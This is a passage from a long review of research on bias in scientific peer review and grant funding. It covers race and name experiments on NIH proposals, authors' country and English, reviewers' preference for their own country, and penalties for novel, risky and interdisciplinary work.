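Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, tested whether reviewers were reacting to race itself by changing the applicants' names on 48 real R01 proposals while keeping their institutions. The new names were ones that Americans associate with white men, white women, Black men or Black women, such as Greg, Anne, Jamal and Latoya. Each of 412 scientists reviewed three proposals, two with a white man's name and one with a name from another group.

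| Name on the proposal | Difference from a white man's name, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| White woman | 0.11 better | 0.40 better to 0.15 worse |
| Black man | 0.13 worse | 0.13 better to 0.40 worse |
| Black woman | 0.15 better | 0.44 better to 0.13 worse |

All these differences could easily be due to chance. Forscher and colleagues had decided that a difference of at least half a point would matter in practice, and they could rule out a difference that large for each group. Half a point is a generous limit, though, because it is larger than the whole gap Erosheva and colleagues found between matched applicants.

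The average difference for Black men and Black women was almost exactly zero, and a rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests that a penalty of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely. Names alone could therefore account for some of the gap between matched applicants, but probably not all of it.

The reviewers may also have behaved better than usual. They knew they were taking part in a study of NIH review, but not that it concerned race or gender. Each read only three proposals, whereas real reviewers read about ten, and no panel met to discuss them. Hoppe and colleagues objected that the study used few proposals, from only four NIH institutes. All the proposals had also eventually been funded, some after revision, so the experiment did not test how reviewers treat proposals too weak to fund.

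Nakamura and colleagues instead removed information that could identify applicants. They took 400 applications from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists matched to them on characteristics and original scores, and 400 chosen at random from the other white applicants. Three new reviewers scored the original version of each application, and three others scored a version without the applicant's name or institution.

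| Applicants | Average score, original | Average score, identity removed |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Removing identities cut the gap by about half, because white applicants' scores got worse and Black applicants' scores hardly changed. The reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.17) in the team's planned comparison, which used the matched applicants. It was statistically significant for the random group, but the team had not preregistered that analysis.

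The team had matched the white scientists' applications to the Black scientists' applications by score, so the two groups should have scored the same when reviewed in their original form. The white scientists' applications did better, probably because of regression to the mean, a problem with noisy scores that also weakened the WSDM analysis. White scientists' applications had better scores on average, so those with scores poor enough to match were more likely to have had an unlucky first review.

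Reviewers may have scored white applicants more generously when they could see a good reputation or a prestigious institution. But the applicants had written their proposals for reviewers who would know who they were. A leading expert on a technique might have left out details, trusting their name to reassure reviewers, and the proposal would look weaker without their name. If so, the effect would fade once applicants learned to write for anonymous review.

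The trial at *Functional Ecology* makes the first explanation more plausible. In that trial, too, only the favored group did worse when names were hidden. All authors had prepared their papers without names, so missing context could not explain the result. However, grant proposals depend more on the applicant's record than papers do, and the ecology trial compared countries, not races.

Carefully removing identifying details from the applications did not fully hide who the applicants were. Reviewers correctly identified Black applicants as Black 58% of the time from the original applications and 28% of the time from the edited ones. They named the applicant or research group in 22% of the edited applications. With other differences taken into account, applicants whom reviewers believed to be Black got slightly better scores. The reviewers knew the study was about anonymity, so some may have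 been trying not to appear prejudiced.

### Why the experiments and the records disagree

Forscher and colleagues changed the names on proposals but kept the topic, institution and scientific record the same, so their experiment measures only how reviewers react to an applicant's apparent race or gender. In the NIH's funding records, applicants of different races also differ, on average, in topic, institution and scientific record, and each of these can affect a score.

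Nakamura and colleagues may have seen a larger effect because they hid the institution and much of the applicant's reputation as well as the name. In their comparison with the random group, the racial gap also shrank by half when they accounted for career stage, low institutional funding, and whether an application was a renewal or a resubmission. The experiments suggest that advantages more common among white scientists, such as a prestigious employer, matter more in the initial reviews than a direct reaction to race. If past discrimination helps explain who has those advantages, reviewers who reward them will prolong its effects, even if they never think about an applicant's race.

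In 2025, the NIH stopped giving numerical scores for investigators and environment. Prakash and colleagues used reviews from 2014 to 2016 to try to predict how this would affect which applications reach discussion. They first estimated what would happen if Black and white applicants had the same distribution of overall scores. The gap in discussion rates almost disappeared, as expected, because overall scores largely determine which applications panels discuss. Equalizing career stage, degree and institutional funding barely reduced the gap, as did equalizing the area of science and the NIH institute.

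They then replaced the old scores for investigators and environment with a simple judgment of adequate or inadequate. With realistic cut-offs, this made little difference to the racial gap. Earlier results from Erosheva and colleagues suggest why. A one-point change in the approach score went with a 0.60-point change in the overall score, compared with 0.06 for investigators and 0.02 for environment. If a famous name makes reviewers more confident in the methods, much of its benefit will remain under the new rules.

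Prakash and colleagues report that the racial gap in NIH funding has narrowed in recent years but still existed in 2022. They had no scores from the new system, so their prediction assumes that reviewers still judge proposals much as they did a decade earlier.

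## What submission records show about authors' country and language

Between 2015 and 2020, *Science* accepted 8.3% of the papers it received from the United States and Canada and 2.5% of those from China. Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues (2026) calculated these rates in *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals*, using the records of 110,303 submissions to *Science* and its sister journal *Science Advances*. At *Science*, papers from China still did worse after the team adjusted for topic, number of authors, gender and the prestige of the authors' institutions.

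Like the racial gap at the NIH, this disparity does not prove bias, since researchers in some countries may be more willing to submit papers that *Science* is unlikely to accept. Some bias is plausible, because showing authors' names helped those in richer countries in the trial at *Functional Ecology*, but the trial does not establish how much. Records are more informative when they include several reviews of the same paper by reviewers from different countries.

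### Reviewers from the author's own country

Dumlao and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Geographical diversity of peer reviewers shapes author success*, used records of 204,718 submissions to 60 journals from the Institute of Physics Publishing. They compared reviewers of the same paper who did and did not work in the same country as its corresponding author (the one who deals with the journal), so differences in quality between papers could not explain the result. They also adjusted for how lenient each reviewer usually was.

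Same-country reviewers were 4.78 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 3.78 to 5.78) to give a positive review, meaning any recommendation other than rejection. *Geographical Representation of Author Country Among Peer Reviewers and Publishing Success*, a conference abstract by the same two researchers, reports that authors from rich, middle-income and poor countries all got better reviews from reviewers in their own country.

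However, authors in some countries are much more likely to get reviewers from their own country. About 30% of American authors' reviewers worked in the same country, compared with 27% for Chinese authors and 14% for Indian authors. These rates were eight to nine times as high as in countries with similar incomes but few reviewers. According to the poster for the same conference, a country's share of all reviewers correlated at 0.98 with how often its authors got a reviewer from that country.

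Dumlao and Teplitskiy call the result geographical representation bias. It can arise even if reviewers everywhere have the same mild preference for work from their own country. Suppose every reviewer likes 50% of papers from abroad and 60% of equally good papers from home. Country A supplies 40% of the reviewers and country B supplies 2%. An editor picks two reviewers at random for each paper and accepts it only if both like it.

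| | Paper from country A | Paper from country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a reviewer is from the same country | 40% | 2% |
| Chance that a reviewer likes the paper | 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 50% = 54% | 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 50% = 50.2% |
| Chance that both reviewers like it | 29% | 25% |

Country B's reviewers favor authors from their own country as much as country A's reviewers do, but there are too few of them to help those authors much. The gap would disappear if the two countries supplied equal numbers of reviewers, or if the editor never sent a paper to a reviewer from the author's country.

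The real effect seems to be smaller. If the preference is 4.78 points in every country, it raises an American author's chance of a positive review by about 1.4 points on average, because only 30% of the reviewers are American. For an author in a similarly rich country with few reviewers, the gain is less than 0.2 points. This difference of just over one point could explain only a small part of a gap like the one at *Science*, though it would affect every paper an author submits.

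### Whether hiding names helps

The publisher had begun letting authors hide their names, so Dumlao and Teplitskiy could test whether anonymity weakens the preference. They relied on the publisher's randomized rollout of the option, which meant that chance partly determined which papers were anonymous. Simply comparing authors who chose anonymity with those who didn't could have been misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

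The study's conclusion about anonymity changed between versions. A 2024 preprint, *Lack of Peer Reviewer Diversity Advantages Authors from Wealthier Countries*, reported that the preference was no longer statistically significant when authors were anonymous, and called anonymity an attractive remedy. The published paper reports that anonymity did not significantly reduce the preference, and recommends recruiting reviewers from more countries instead. The poster reports a reduction of 0.67 percentage points (p = 0.07). Anonymity may help a little, but the study does not establish that it does.

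Even when authors are anonymous, reviewers could favor papers from their own country because they recognize the authors, as many did in the ecology trial. They could also favor these papers without guessing where they came from, because researchers in the same country may have similar training and admire the same topics and methods.

Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026) tested the second explanation in *Homophily in grant evaluations*, using all 37,073 applications to the European Research Council from 2019 to 2023. The council funds basic research in Europe. Its reviewers know who is applying and score each project from 1 to 5. In the first round, reviewers who shared both the applicant's citizenship and country of work scored projects 0.16 points higher than other reviewers of the same proposal, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The gap was 0.08 points for reviewers who shared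 only citizenship, 0.06 for those who shared only a country of work, and 0.02 for those who shared the applicant's gender.

To check for shared interests, the two measured how closely each proposal resembled the reviewer's most-cited papers, whether the reviewer and applicant had coauthors in common, and whether the reviewer usually handled the topic. The preference did not change when they adjusted for these measures, so shared interests probably do not explain it.

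Reviewers from the same country as an applicant might also know more about them. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub reasoned that better-informed reviewers should give more very high scores and more very low ones, since they can better tell strong applicants from weak ones. Same-country reviewers gave more top scores but no more bottom scores, which counts against better knowledge as the main cause of their higher scores. The higher scores could still be right, though, if foreign reviewers underrate good universities they have barely heard of.

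Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub also estimated how much the preference raises applicants' chances of funding. The estimated gain was 1.7 percentage points for applicants in the five countries with the most applications (Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Spain), who are more likely to have panelists from their own country, and 0.8 points for everyone else. The overall success rate was 14.2%. These estimates are less certain than the results on individual scores, because each proposal gets only one panel decision and there is no second decision to compare it with.

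Dumlao and Teplitskiy suggest that funders could limit such matches, and note that the World Trade Organization keeps citizens of the countries in a dispute off its panels. A physics journal that did the same would lose nearly a third of its current reviewers for American papers. Recruiting reviewers from more countries avoids this problem, but the researchers warn that some countries may have few who are qualified.

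### The same abstract from a rich or a poor country

Experiments can also test whether reviewers everywhere look down on research from certain countries. In an experiment published in 2017 by Matthew Harris and his colleagues at Imperial College London, 347 clinicians in England rated the same research abstracts twice, a month apart. For the second rating, the team switched each abstract's source from a rich country to a poor one, or the reverse. Richard Smith (2017), in *Strong evidence of bias against research from low income countries*, praised the design because comparing each clinician's two ratings of the same abstract controls for both the quality of the research and the reviewer.

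The clinicians were more likely to recommend an abstract to a colleague when it seemed to come from a rich country. They also considered three of the four abstracts more relevant in that case, according to Healthcare Economist. But the country made little difference to how strong they thought the evidence was.

Harris told Reuters Health, in *Physicians may be biased against research from poor nations*, that people discount research from poor countries "prematurely and unfairly". That may be too strong, because the result is about relevance. A doctor in London can reasonably doubt that a program from a much poorer health system would work in an English hospital and still accept that the study was sound. The doubt becomes a bias if the doctor applies it to findings that would hold anywhere.

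In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 4,147 scientists in astronomy, cardiology, materials science, political science, psychology and public health. Each scientist scored one abstract on originality, credibility, significance and clarity, for a total between 4 and 20. The abstract's invented authors worked at a famous American university, a less prestigious American one, or a similarly ranked university in a country with a weaker reputation in science.

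The author's country and university made almost no difference to the scores. Across the six fields, the 99% confidence intervals ruled out effects larger than about 0.3 points in either direction, or a tenth of a standard deviation. The team also asked whether the scientists would open the full paper and whether they would accept the abstract for a conference. The estimates from these yes-or-no questions were less precise and do not rule out a somewhat larger effect.

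The results of the two experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Harris found an effect on relevance and recommendations but not on the strength of the evidence, and Nielsen's main score covered originality and credibility but not relevance to the reader's own work. In public health, the field closest to Harris's, Nielsen and colleagues did find that scientists were less interested in opening the full paper when the author worked outside the United States. However, this was one of two significant results in 36 comparisons, and the other went against the more prestigious university, so both may be flukes.

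Nielsen's team also tested a milder contrast than Harris, who compared rich countries with poor ones. The universities it chose had enough research to appear in an international ranking, and some were in southern Europe. Only about 7% of the scientists it invited finished the survey, and those most inclined to judge by reputation may have ignored the invitation.

Neither experiment involved a real decision, and Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that effects could be larger when reviewers have more at stake. Their result also doesn't rule out that reviewers favor abstracts from their own country. They recruited scientists from around the world, so slight preferences for different home countries could have largely cancelled out in the averages.

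### Papers in imperfect English

A journal can delete an author's name and country, but the writing may still suggest where the author comes from. Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, tested whether nonstandard English lowers reviewers' opinion of the science. They took four abstracts about language and communication, had them translated into Chinese and back, and edited the results to keep the content the same and the meaning clear. The new versions had misplaced articles, odd tenses and missing plurals. Researchers in the field then rated the abstracts' scientific quality on a five-point scale.

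Of the 96 people who received a working version of the study's survey, only 37 rated all four abstracts and 43 rated none. Because of a programming error, half of the participants saw every abstract in standard English instead of two in each style. In the planned analysis, abstracts in nonstandard English got lower ratings (p = 0.048), but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the team left out people who had not finished.

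The error allowed a comparison between participants who saw two of the abstracts in nonstandard English and participants who saw all of them in standard English. Only the first group rated those two abstracts lower than the others. This suggests that the language rather than the content lowered the ratings (p = 0.03), but Politzer-Ahles and colleagues devised the comparison only after discovering the error. They also did not check whether readers understood both versions equally well, and they call the results inconclusive.

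Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, analyzed 76,453 double-blind reviews of ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2024. They used software to count the sentences that praised or criticized the writing. The study was observational, so differences between the papers themselves could affect the results. As a rough guide to authors' language, they checked whether Stanford would require an English test from applicants in the author's country. This puts Dutch and German authors in the same group as Chinese ones, so they also analyzed authors from Asia and from China separately.

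Papers with more authors from these places got lower ratings, less praise for their writing and more criticism of it. The table shows how strong these associations were before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Coefficients are in standard deviations of the outcome, and an asterisk marks those that are not statistically significant.

| | English test required | Asia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
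| Rating | −0.042 → −0.026 | −0.038 → −0.015 | −0.031 → −0.003* |
| Praise of writing | −0.018 → −0.008* | −0.029 → −0.018 | −0.031 → −0.027 |
| Criticism of writing | 0.022 → 0.011 | 0.026 → 0.005* | 0.021 → 0.007* |

Lepp and Smith interpret the gaps as bias. They adjusted for reviewers' other comments, such as those on novelty and accuracy, but had no separate measure of the papers' clarity. Some papers may really have been harder to read, and reviewers are supposed to judge clarity.

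Every gap shrank after ChatGPT's release. Lepp and Smith considered most of these changes inconclusive because the error bars before and after overlap, but requiring no overlap is a strict test. Comparing the coefficients directly gives p-values of about 0.01 or less for the changes in ratings and criticism of papers from Asia, so chance is an unlikely explanation for those changes.

It is harder to say whether ChatGPT was the cause. Authors may have used it to correct their English, but reviewers may also have used it to write their reviews. The mix of reviewers could have changed too. One person Lepp and Smith interviewed had noticed many more reviewers from China. If those reviewers favored papers from their own country, as reviewers did at the physics journals, ratings of Chinese papers would have risen even without ChatGPT.

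The interviews, with 13 researchers whose first language was not English and one area chair, suggest why better grammar might not remove a bias. Several people said that grammar mistakes made them think an author was foreign, which lowered their trust in the science. Once ChatGPT had removed the mistakes, some began to treat its style, including words like "delve", as the new sign of a foreign author. One reviewer from China said he graded papers more harshly when he thought they came from China, the opposite of the usual preference for one's own country. The interviews are too few to show how common these habits are.

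Two of the people interviewed also thought that reviewers undervalued research on languages other than English. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) used a language model to search reviews from language technology conferences for remarks that showed bias about the language a paper studied. The model flagged 14.79% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, compared with 0.37% for papers on English. About 30% of the flagged reviews of non-English papers were biased in the paper's favor, so roughly one in ten of all reviews of these papers was biased against the paper. The comparison with English is somewhat uneven, though, because reviewers have little reason to complain that a paper studies English.

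## Field experiments and records on novel, risky and interdisciplinary work

Reviewers may also mark work down for what it proposes, whoever wrote it. Scientists often complain that peer review favors safe, familiar research. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, recall that *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces of physics, as "too removed from reality". Such stories can't show whether the complaint is true in general, because people tend to remember the great ideas that journals rejected better than the ones that reviewers welcomed. Testing it requires a measure of novelty that doesn't depend on hindsight.

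### Measuring novelty

Most measures of novelty treat a new idea as a new combination of old ones. In medicine, librarians label each published article with keywords from a standard list called Medical Subject Headings. An article with 12 keywords has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 keyword pairs. If 10 of those pairs have never appeared in an earlier article, about 15% of the pairs are new.

A paper's reference list gives another measure. Researchers count how often two journals appear together in the reference lists of all papers from one year, then shuffle the citations at random to see how often they would appear together by chance. The score for the pair is:

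z = (actual count − average count in the shuffles) / standard deviation in the shuffles

If two journals appear together 40 times, and the shuffles give an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, then z is −3 and the pairing is unusual. Teplitskiy and colleagues call a paper novel if its most unusual pairs have very low scores, and conventional if its typical pair has a high score. A paper can be both, for example by citing mostly standard sources for its field plus a few unexpected ones.

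Researchers can also measure a paper's novelty from its text, for instance by counting the two-word phrases in its title and abstract that no earlier paper used.

Novel work is not always risky. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Most doctors blamed stress and acid, so the idea was very new, but it was fairly easy to test. Marshall swallowed the bacteria and got an inflamed stomach. By contrast, the scientists who raced to make insulin by gene splicing in the late 1970s used established techniques. They had little reason to doubt the basic science, but they could easily have failed to make it work or lost the race.

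Interdisciplinary work can be routine if many people have combined the same fields before. However, *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) cites a correlation of 0.887 between a common measure of interdisciplinarity and the novelty measure based on pairs of journals. The two are correlated because both use a paper's references.

### A randomized grant competition

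*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for ideas about a disease of the hormone system and received 150 single-author proposals of about six pages each. The 12 best would win $2,500 each and shape a later call for $1 million in research grants.

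The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers. About a third had published on the disease, about a third hadn't but had a coauthor who had, and the rest had no such link. Each reviewer scored the likely impact of 15 randomly chosen proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

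The team measured intellectual distance, or how far a proposal's subject lies from the reviewer's own expertise, by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's publications. It then ranked all reviewer-proposal pairs from closest to most distant. Because the team had assigned proposals at random, it could compare the scores that near and distant reviewers gave the same proposal, and adjust for how strict each reviewer was.

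Reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own work. Scores rose steadily with the distance between reviewer and proposal, by about 0.9 points from the closest pairs to the most distant (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 1.5). This is a considerable effect, about half the 1.7-point standard deviation of scores for the same proposal, adjusted for each reviewer's strictness. In a simpler comparison, reviewers who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had.

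The choice of reviewer could therefore change which proposals won. When the team ranked the proposals by the closest reviewer's score alone, the proposals moved an average of 32 places from their original ranks. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places on average. Much of the movement must be noise, though, because a single score is much less reliable than an average of 14 scores.

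### The penalty for novelty

Boudreau and colleagues could not assign novelty at random, because it is part of the proposal. They compared different proposals and adjusted for topic, length, references and figures, and for the applicants' publications and citations. They had this information only for some applicants from the medical school's own university, which left 689 scores.

With these adjustments, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points below the least novel ones (95% confidence interval roughly 1.4 to 3.9). This estimate assumes a linear relationship, but the actual one was curved. At low levels of novelty, small increases were associated with better scores, and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

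An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), reported a smaller figure. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150.

The novelty result is much less secure than the result on distance. Without adjustments, the most and least novel proposals differed by only 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. The team points out that adding more controls generally made the penalty larger, so the novel proposals probably didn't score lower because they were weaker. But a result that appears only after many adjustments depends heavily on choosing the right ones. The 689 scores also came from only about 50 proposals, each with about 14 reviewers. Because novelty varies between proposals and not between reviewers, 50 is a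 better guide to the strength of the evidence than 689.

### Prejudice, information or feasibility

Reviewers could not have been favoring famous authors, because they didn't know who the authors were. If they were protecting their own work from competitors, one would expect them to be harshest on proposals that were both novel and close to their field. The team found no clear sign of this, and senior and junior reviewers responded similarly to a proposal's distance from their field. However, the estimate for novel, close proposals was very imprecise, so rivalry remains possible.

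The team found that distant reviewers gave higher scores on average than experts did, with no more scatter. Simply knowing less about a subject should have made their scores more scattered but no higher on average. The team concluded that experts notice more in a proposal, and that they mostly notice flaws. A proposal usually states the promise of an idea on its first page, but a reviewer may need years of laboratory experience to see that a particular measurement won't work.

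This explanation makes it hard to say who is biased. Either the close reviewers saw real problems and the distant ones were too generous, or the close reviewers were too harsh because they exaggerated small problems in methods they knew well. The study did not measure the quality of the proposals, so it shows that a reviewer's field affects the score but not which score was right.

The team suspected that experts misjudge unfamiliar ideas by applying rules that work only for familiar ones. Reviewers may also have doubted that the novel projects would work, but in the 2012 version only a minority of the novelty penalty could be related to such doubts. The team could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average, which would make their low scores accurate.

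### Novel manuscripts at 49 journals

Teplitskiy and colleagues found no penalty for novelty at journals. They used records of 20,538 submissions to *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, two biology journals, and 6,785 submissions to 47 journals from the Institute of Physics Publishing. They adjusted for the journal, the number of authors and references, and other characteristics of the papers. The most novel fifth of papers had an acceptance rate 5.9 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.6), against an average of 32%.

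Conventional papers did better still, with the most conventional fifth accepted at a rate 19.9 percentage points above the least conventional fifth. At *Cell*, however, conventional papers did worse. Overall, papers that combined a few unusual pairings of sources with a mostly familiar set had the best chance of acceptance.

The records also show where the preference for novelty arose:

| Stage | Advantage of the most novel fifth over the least novel, all journals with data | At *Cell* |
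|---|---|---|
| Editor sends the paper to reviewers | 5.6 points | 14.5 points |
| Reviewer recommends acceptance or revision | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Editor accepts a reviewed paper, given equally favorable reviews | 7.0 points | 18.1 points |

Editors were therefore responsible for most of the effect. Reviewers at the physics journals also favored novel papers, by 5.8 points, but reviewers overall were close to neutral. Editors may prefer novel papers because they hope for citations. The team estimated that the most novel papers got almost 30% more citations in their first year than the least novel ones. Over five years, more novel papers got fewer citations, but this result was based on fewer papers and depended on which controls the team used.

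The study's main weakness is that it leaves out rejected papers that the team could not find in print elsewhere. The team needed the published version of each paper to calculate its novelty, and it could not trace 46% of the papers that *Cell* had rejected. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel papers and 100 conventional ones and accepts 20 of each. If researchers can trace 40 of the rejected novel papers and 60 of the rejected conventional ones, they will calculate acceptance rates of 33% (20/60) for novel papers and 25% (20/80) for conventional ones. The journal would seem to favor novel papers by eight percentage points, even though it accepted both kinds at the same rate.

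Nobody knows whether rejected novel papers are harder to trace. The team had both the submitted and published versions of 2,778 papers sent to *Cell*, and the two versions' novelty scores correlated at 0.75. This suggests that revisions didn't distort the measure much, but it is little evidence about papers that were never published.

### Where novel and highly cited papers end up

Most earlier research used only published papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a large 2017 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that novel papers took longer to attract citations and appeared in journals with relatively low impact factors (few citations per paper on average). The best-known journals may reject novel work, or its authors may not submit it to them. If authors submit novel papers to less prestigious journals, those papers could be more likely than others to be accepted at every journal where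 they are submitted and still end up in less prestigious ones.

Because citations to novel work are delayed, a funder that checks its reviewers' decisions by counting citations after two or three years will undervalue that work and may conclude that the reviewers were right to reject it.

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero examined how well journals select papers by tracking manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. They compared the citations of accepted papers with those of rejected papers that appeared elsewhere (Bloom, *Peer review and gatekeeping*, BMJ blog, 2014). The three journals accepted 62 of 1,008 manuscripts, and other journals published 757 of the rejected ones (*Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, Physics Today, 2014).

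The accepted papers got more citations on average, so the selection had some value, although appearing in a famous journal also attracts citations. But the journals rejected all 14 papers that later got the most citations. Editors turned down 12 of these without sending them to reviewers.

The journals accepted less than 8% of the papers that were eventually published, so choosing at random would have rejected all 14 highly cited papers about a third of the time. Rejecting all 14 is more surprising for journals that chose better than chance on average, and it suggests that they were much better at weeding out weak papers than at spotting exceptional ones. It isn't direct evidence of a novelty penalty, because a highly cited paper need not be novel, and editors may have thought that some of the papers belonged in specialist journals.

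### Risky grants at the NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied risk instead, using 103,164 grant periods that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2015. All were R01 grants or close equivalents. Scientists could apply for a renewal at the end of each period, and about 45% of the grants were renewed. They had no access to the proposals, so Azoulay and Greenblatt judged each project's risk from the papers it produced. They used four measures of risk and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, after adjusting for the scientist's career, the institution and the field.

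| Measure | What counts as risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap in citations between the grant's most and least successful papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | A paper that later work cites without citing the sources it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Combinations of keywords new to the scientist | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | Combinations of keywords that other grant holders in the same area were not using | 4.0 points lower |

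Grants were renewed more often when their papers were novel, meaning that they used keyword pairs that had first appeared in the medical literature within the past three years. This advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk, and adjusting for novelty hardly changed that penalty. A study that used novelty as a proxy for risk would therefore have wrongly concluded that riskier grants were renewed more often.

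These are correlations, and some have explanations other than reviewer bias. A scientist who has moved to a new subject may not want to renew the old grant, and the data don't distinguish scientists who applied and failed from those who never applied. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that most grant holders do apply, because their laboratories depend on the money. They also found a similar penalty for pivoting when the original proposal had planned a move into a new area.

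Azoulay and Greenblatt think the penalty for risk is excessive, though a funder might also be right to impose one, since it has to account for money spent on failures. They give two reasons. The penalty was generally larger for new investigators and in more novel areas, where reviewers know least about what a project might be worth and a funder has most to learn from trying. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones also produced papers that patents cited more often, which could mean that they had been held to a higher standard. For the measure based on extreme outcomes, however, this advantage reversed after adjusting for how productive the earlier grant had been.

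The patent result is an outcome test, and such tests are hard to apply to risky research. Risky grants were renewed less often and had better outcomes, so Gaebler and Goel's combined test would also indicate that they faced a higher bar. But that test can wrongly indicate a higher bar when one group is more split between strong and weak cases, as group C was, and risky research almost by definition has a wide spread of good and bad results. Patents also measure usefulness to industry, which is only part of what the NIH funds.

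### When reviewers are divided

Most funders rank proposals by their average score. Critics argue that this favors projects nobody dislikes over those that some reviewers love.

| | Scores | Average | Variance (standard deviation squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Proposal B | 9, 9, 9, 4, 3 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

A funder that goes by the average will choose A. An average gives equal weight to praise and criticism, but the scale stops at 9. If two of five reviewers give a proposal a 4 and a 3, it can't average more than 6.8, however much the other three admire it. When money is so short that only proposals averaging 7 or more get funded, two scores that low are enough to keep any proposal from being funded. Panel discussion may give critics still more influence, because Lane and colleagues found that reviewers respond more to other people's low scores than to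 high ones.

A funder might do well to back projects like B, which a few experts think are outstanding, because a failed project costs no more than its grant, while a breakthrough can be worth hundreds of grants. But the two critics may have noticed a fatal flaw in B. If experts who work close to a proposal's topic see problems that others miss, as Boudreau and colleagues suggest, some low scores should count for more than they do in an average.

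Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants which kind of proposal they would rather fund. The researchers ranked four proposals at a time, in four rounds. For each proposal, they saw the title of a real grant and 30 invented review scores, with the average and spread of those scores, and could open the abstract.

The average score mattered most. An increase of one standard deviation in the average raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. The scientists also favored proposals that reviewers disagreed about, and an increase of one standard deviation in the variance raised the chance by 1.8 percentage points. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower for one more point of variance, which is enough to put proposal B ahead of proposal A.

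In one comparison, two proposals had the same average score of 6.3, with variances of 3.3 and 9.5. Both ranked near the middle of the list by average score, but the scientists' preferences placed the higher-variance proposal at the 63rd percentile and the other at the 44th.

Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of scores, including some from earlier studies of grant review. Doing so would have replaced about 5% of the funded proposals, or about 10% using the preferences of scientists who worked closer to the topic. Those scientists favored disagreement among reviewers more than the others did.

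The preference for proposals with divided scores weakened when money was tight. In a separate experiment, 250 scientists each picked four proposals out of ten and then had to drop one. They tended to drop one whose scores were lower on average and more divided than those of the proposals they kept. When they could add a fifth proposal instead, they showed no preference for divided scores.

Only about 9% of the scientists the team contacted finished the experiments. Showing participants the spread of scores next to the average may also have suggested that they should use the spread. More importantly, the team invented the scores, so the experiments measure what scientists want from a funding rule, not whether funding divisive proposals leads to better science.

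Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found the same for manuscripts. The evidence so far therefore doesn't support the assumption that novel work divides reviewers, which the usual argument against averaging scores also relies on. Averaging may be unfair to divisive work, but it doesn't follow that averaging causes a novelty penalty. In the grant competition, reviewers in general gave very novel proposals lower scores.

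Some foundations have tried giving a reviewer a "golden ticket", which guarantees funding for one proposal whatever the other reviewers think. This would help proposal B, but not a novel proposal that every reviewer finds mildly disappointing.

### Interdisciplinary proposals and papers

Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, tested another common complaint, that funders neglect work between fields. They used 18,476 proposals submitted to an Australian Research Council program between 2010 and 2014, across the sciences, arts and humanities. According to Nature Asia, their measure of interdisciplinarity took into account how much of each field a proposal contained and how different the fields were. A mix of history and physics would therefore count as more interdisciplinary than a mix of physics and chemistry. The more interdisciplinary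 a proposal was, the less likely it was to get funding, whatever its year, main field or number of fields.

Interdisciplinary projects may be harder to do well, and the records don't distinguish this from bias. The reviewers may also have lacked the right expertise. Bammer argues in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* that researchers from a single discipline may be poorly equipped to judge how a project plans to combine several. Xiang and colleagues cite a study by Seeber and colleagues that fits this explanation. In that study, the penalty for interdisciplinary proposals was weaker when the funder did not organize its panels by discipline.

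Xiang and colleagues examined 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals from the Institute of Physics Publishing. They measured how interdisciplinary a paper's topic was, using its title and abstract, and how interdisciplinary its knowledge base was, using the works it cited. For both they used the same formula:

I = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

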